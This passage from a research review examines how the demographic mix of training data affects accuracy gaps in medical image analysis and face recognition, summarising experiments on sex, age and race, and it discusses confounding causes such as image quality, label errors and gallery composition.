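Training on men gave the higher score in all eight comparisons for men and in seven of the eight for women. Čevora and colleagues single out the left kidney in AMOS as a significant improvement for women. Some other results depend on the measure. For women's right kidneys in TotalSegmentator, for example, the overlap improved by 3.6% but the error at the organ's boundary grew by 20.5%.

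They suggest that the men's scans were more varied. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres among men and 69 among women. If this is the reason, a wider spread made a group's examples more useful, the opposite of what Li and colleagues' bounds suggest. That would fit the one-neuron calculation, in which the narrow group was less informative. But organ volume is only one kind of variety, and the experiment compared only two mixes, so it doesn't show what happens between 0% and 100%.

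Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built training sets of about 3,500 images with seven different proportions of women. They matched the age distributions and used equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. Their baseline network had a higher AUC for men when men were the majority. Its AUC was about equal for both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the training data, and higher for women only when the data included no men.

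Women's AUC still tended to rise with their share, so the effect was uneven between the sexes rather than reversed. The researchers ran each mix five times and did no significance tests. They contrast their results with an earlier study that found no significant difference between the sexes for a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. They suggest that the larger dataset made that network less sensitive to the imbalance.

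Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, used smartphone photographs and tested five different proportions of women. They found no significant trend with that proportion after correcting for multiple tests. Their network averaged 68.7% accuracy on men and 65.0% on women, a difference they report as highly significant.

Both results are uncertain because the network, though trained on 50 datasets, was tested on only two sets of patients, each with 52 women and 52 men. With so few patients, the standard error of the difference between the sexes is about 6.5 percentage points. The 3.7-point gap could therefore be due to which patients were in the test sets, and retraining the network 50 times doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The training mix could also have an effect of several points that went undetected.

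Raumanns and colleagues found a gap in AUC between age groups that depended little on group size. AUC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and lowest for those over 80, even when the younger group made up 5% of the training data and the older group 35%. They suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin.

In breast MRI, by contrast, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that younger patients' scans were harder to learn than older patients', and that balancing the training data by difficulty didn't remove the gap. Training on biased labels produced by another model made the bias worse. Which age group is disadvantaged therefore depends on the disease and the type of image, so a rule such as "add more older patients" won't work everywhere.

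### Audits of face recognition

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Larrazabal and colleagues report that the software misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up audit in 2019. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* cites it among works in which more data from a group is expected to improve accuracy on that group.

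The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial face identification algorithms in 2019. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) write in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* that NIST found gender or racial bias in many of the algorithms, but not all. The testers suspected that the training data or methods caused the bias, but couldn't investigate because the algorithms were proprietary.

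Face recognition systems differ from the classifiers discussed so far because the people they must recognise are usually not in their training data. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system measures how similar two lists are. In verification, it accepts a pair of photographs as a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that it accepts.

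*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured this rate on FairFace photographs. For one system, the rates relative to the median group were as follows.

| Group | Relative false match rate |
|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 2.1 |
| East Asian | 1.2 |
| Black | 1.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.0 |
| Latino | 0.7 |
| White | 0.3 |

Women's rate was 2.5 times men's. Seven openly available systems had smaller differences between groups. The highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 times at CCTV quality, so poorer images widened the relative gap only slightly.

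Such ratios depend on the threshold, so they mean little without it. Suppose that similarity scores between different people follow a normal distribution, and one group's scores average 0.3 standard deviations higher than another's. At a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people from the lower-scoring group, the other group's false match rate is 2.6 times as high. At one in 100,000, it is 3.7 times as high. A stricter threshold reduces false matches for both groups but raises the ratio between them.

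The ratios also depend on the test labels. For the system in the table, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups rose from 8.7 to 15.7 with a different cut-off for duplicates. If two photographs of one person are labelled as different people, a correct match counts as a false one. A few such errors can make up most of the measured false match rate for a group with very few real false matches.

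In court, an expert may express a face comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the similarity is if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. The study found that using one calibration for everyone made this ratio too high for Indian and Black faces and too low for White faces. It would therefore overstate the evidence against Indian and Black suspects.

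### Training on different racial mixes

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, changed the training data directly. They used a dataset with 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. They then tested networks trained on one category by having them classify pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people, with 6,000 pairs per category.

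For African and Caucasian faces, training on the same category worked best by a wide margin. For Asian and Indian faces, training on Caucasian faces worked better, with all four recognition methods:

| Method | Asian faces, Asian training | Asian faces, Caucasian training | Indian faces, Indian training | Indian faces, Caucasian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 71.8% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 81.2% |
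| CenterLoss | 66.6% | 72.3% | 71.6% | 75.2% |
| SphereFace | 69.2% | 75.4% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 69.5% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 77.1% |

Each figure averages five runs, and most of the differences are far larger than the variation between runs. This is much stronger evidence for a reversal than Li and colleagues' CelebA test.

The reversals occurred only for Asian and Indian faces, and they may have more to do with the photographs than with the faces. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training images than in the test images, while African and Caucasian faces had similar sizes in both. Cropping all the faces to the same size and retraining would show how much of the effect remains.

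They also tried 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and measured bias by the variance of the four accuracies. With ArcFace, the variance was 13.5 for a balanced mix and 8.2 for a mix with 30% African faces and equal shares of the other groups. They conclude that a skewed dataset can be fairer than a balanced one.

This evidence is weak for small changes in the mix. In one series, African faces replaced Indian faces in three equal steps, raising the African share from 25% to 30%, and the variance went from 13.3 to 10.4, then 12.2, then 8.2. Replacing fewer than 100 people at a time is unlikely to have such erratic effects, so much of the difference is probably random. Low variance also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The variance was lowest with 25% African and 75% Asian faces, but average accuracy was highest with 75% African and 25% Caucasian faces.

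A further test added feature noise by blurring a random patch of the face in 10% to 50% of the training photographs. Moderate noise slightly raised accuracy for African and Caucasian faces, which already had the stronger representations, but not for the groups with weaker ones.

*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) started with 28,000 people, halved the number in one group without replacing those removed, and compared three ways of choosing whom to keep. An ethnicity classifier scored how strongly each face resembled its recorded group.

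| People kept in the African group | Accuracy on African faces |
|---|---|
| All | 93.4% |
| Half, highest scores | 92.8% |
| Half, at random | 91.9% |
| Half, lowest scores | 90.0% |

Halving the group lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points, depending on which people remained. For Asian faces, the three choices of whom to keep gave almost identical results. A group's share therefore does not fully describe its data, even when the number of people is the same.

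Collecting more photographs of the same people can also help. Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 images to one category, either as five more images of each of 2,500 people or as ten images of each of 1,250 new people. The extra images of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. Different photographs of one person teach the network which changes in appearance to ignore. Repeated X-rays of one patient offer less of this benefit when the network has to recognise a disease rather than a person.

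### Men and women in face identification

Cherepanova and colleagues studied identification, in which the system searches a gallery of known people for the closest match. They trained on 70,000 CelebA images of 3,967 people, varied the share of women in steps of ten percentage points, and tested on equal numbers of men and women.

Accuracy on each sex generally rose with its share of the people in the training data, most steeply between zero and 10%. For most models, accuracy on women dipped slightly once their share passed 80%, while accuracy on men showed no such dip. Accuracy was equal for the two sexes only when about 90% of the people in the training data were women.

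A second experiment kept the number of people fixed and varied the number of images per person. Accuracy for either sex fell once that sex supplied more than 60% of the images. This reversal came largely from a standard training setting that shows the network every person equally often, however few images that person has. Networks trained without this setting were much less sensitive to the balance of images between the sexes.

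The proportion of men and women in the gallery also affects accuracy. Networks rarely confuse a man with a woman, so adding women to a gallery mainly lowers accuracy for women. Suppose each wrong person of the same sex has a 0.1% chance of looking more similar than the right one. Accuracy is then about $0.999^N$, where $N$ is the number of such people. In a gallery of 406 people, that gives 92% for a sex that makes up 20% of the gallery and 72% for one that makes up 80%.

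A random split of an unbalanced dataset gives the training set and the gallery the same mix of groups. Having few training examples then lowers accuracy on the minority, but having few wrong candidates in the gallery raises it. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that these effects can cancel and hide a bias that would reappear with a different gallery.

They found that even untrained networks with random weights were more accurate on men when the gallery was balanced. Training data can't have caused that gap, so something in the photographs must make men easier to match, perhaps because their hairstyle or background varies less.

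### Causes that vary together

An audit of a finished system measures the gap in accuracy between groups but doesn't vary its possible causes. A group with few training examples may also have worse photographs, more wrong labels, a different rate of disease or a harder task. Testing each of these explanations requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | A test that would help to isolate it |
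|---|---|
| Too few examples | Change the group's share with the total and label mix fixed |
| Poorer images | Degrade the other group's images to the same quality |
| Wrong test labels | Have experts relabel test images from both groups |
| Disease frequency | Match the frequency in both groups |
| A shortcut such as a drain | Compare patients with the same treatment |
| A harder task | Compare groups after training on ample, clean data from each |

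Even a controlled change in the minority fraction can change several things at once, as the chest X-ray and face-size examples show. Wrong test labels are especially hard to detect using data from only one hospital, because a classifier that finds cases the doctors missed will appear to raise false alarms.

Artificial faces offer more control because researchers can generate equal numbers from each group and degrade them all in the same way. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) balanced its artificial faces by race, but notes that the generator reproduces the distribution of the photographs it learned from. Equal numbers therefore don't ensure that the faces are equally realistic across groups.

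The forensic study compared each group's false match rate on artificial faces with its rate on real ones. The rank correlation was 0.75 for edited photographs (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 for CCTV stills. Artificial faces give some indication of which groups have more false matches, but they are a poor substitute for real images at CCTV quality, where a false match may lead the police to the wrong person.
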